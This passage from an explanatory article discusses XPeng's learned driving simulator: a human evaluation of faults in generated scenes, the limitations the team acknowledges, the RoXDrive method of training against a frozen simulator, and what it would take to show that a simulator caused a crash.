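XPeng's team also asked people to mark visible faults in videos of 30 driving scenes generated by both versions. The new version had fewer or less serious faults in 17 scenes and the old one in 11, with two ties. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

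The team acknowledges two main limitations. The simulator can run for more than 30 seconds, but it may fail to restore parts of a scene after they have been hidden for a long time or the car has travelled far. A car that drives round the block could return to a street with a different layout. The simulator can also produce sudden jumps or inconsistent behaviour if its instructions about the scene contradict one another over time. The team doesn't test how either limitation affects a policy trained in the simulator.

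The report also describes RoXDrive, a published method by Lin, Zheng and colleagues. RoXDrive keeps the simulator frozen while reinforcement learning updates the policy, with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. Any error in the simulator therefore persists throughout training, as in the Doom experiment. XPeng presents RoXDrive as a public example, not as a description of its own system, so it is unknown whether the company updates its simulator during training.

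### What it would take to blame a simulator for a crash

A crash involving a policy trained in a learned simulator wouldn't by itself show that the simulator was at fault. A sensor may have missed the obstacle, the policy may have copied a bad habit from human drivers, or the reward may have put too much weight on speed. An investigator would need to check several things:

- The simulator gets this kind of situation wrong, for example by making cyclists disappear at night.
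- The policy handled the situation correctly before its simulated practice and incorrectly afterwards.
- The fault goes away when developers correct the simulator and repeat the training.

Only the developer is likely to have the earlier policy, the simulator and the training records needed for these checks. None of the developers discussed here reports having run the checks for a crash.

Even a developer with all the records could overlook the cause. Developers often investigate a failure by recreating it in simulation from a recording of the moments before it, as XPeng does. But if the policy learned the mistake in the same simulator, the simulator may repeat the error that led to the mistake. The cyclist disappears again, the simulated car drives on, and no collision occurs. The developer could conclude that the policy is safe and that the crash had some other cause, unless they compare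 the simulation with the original recording and notice that the cyclist is missing.
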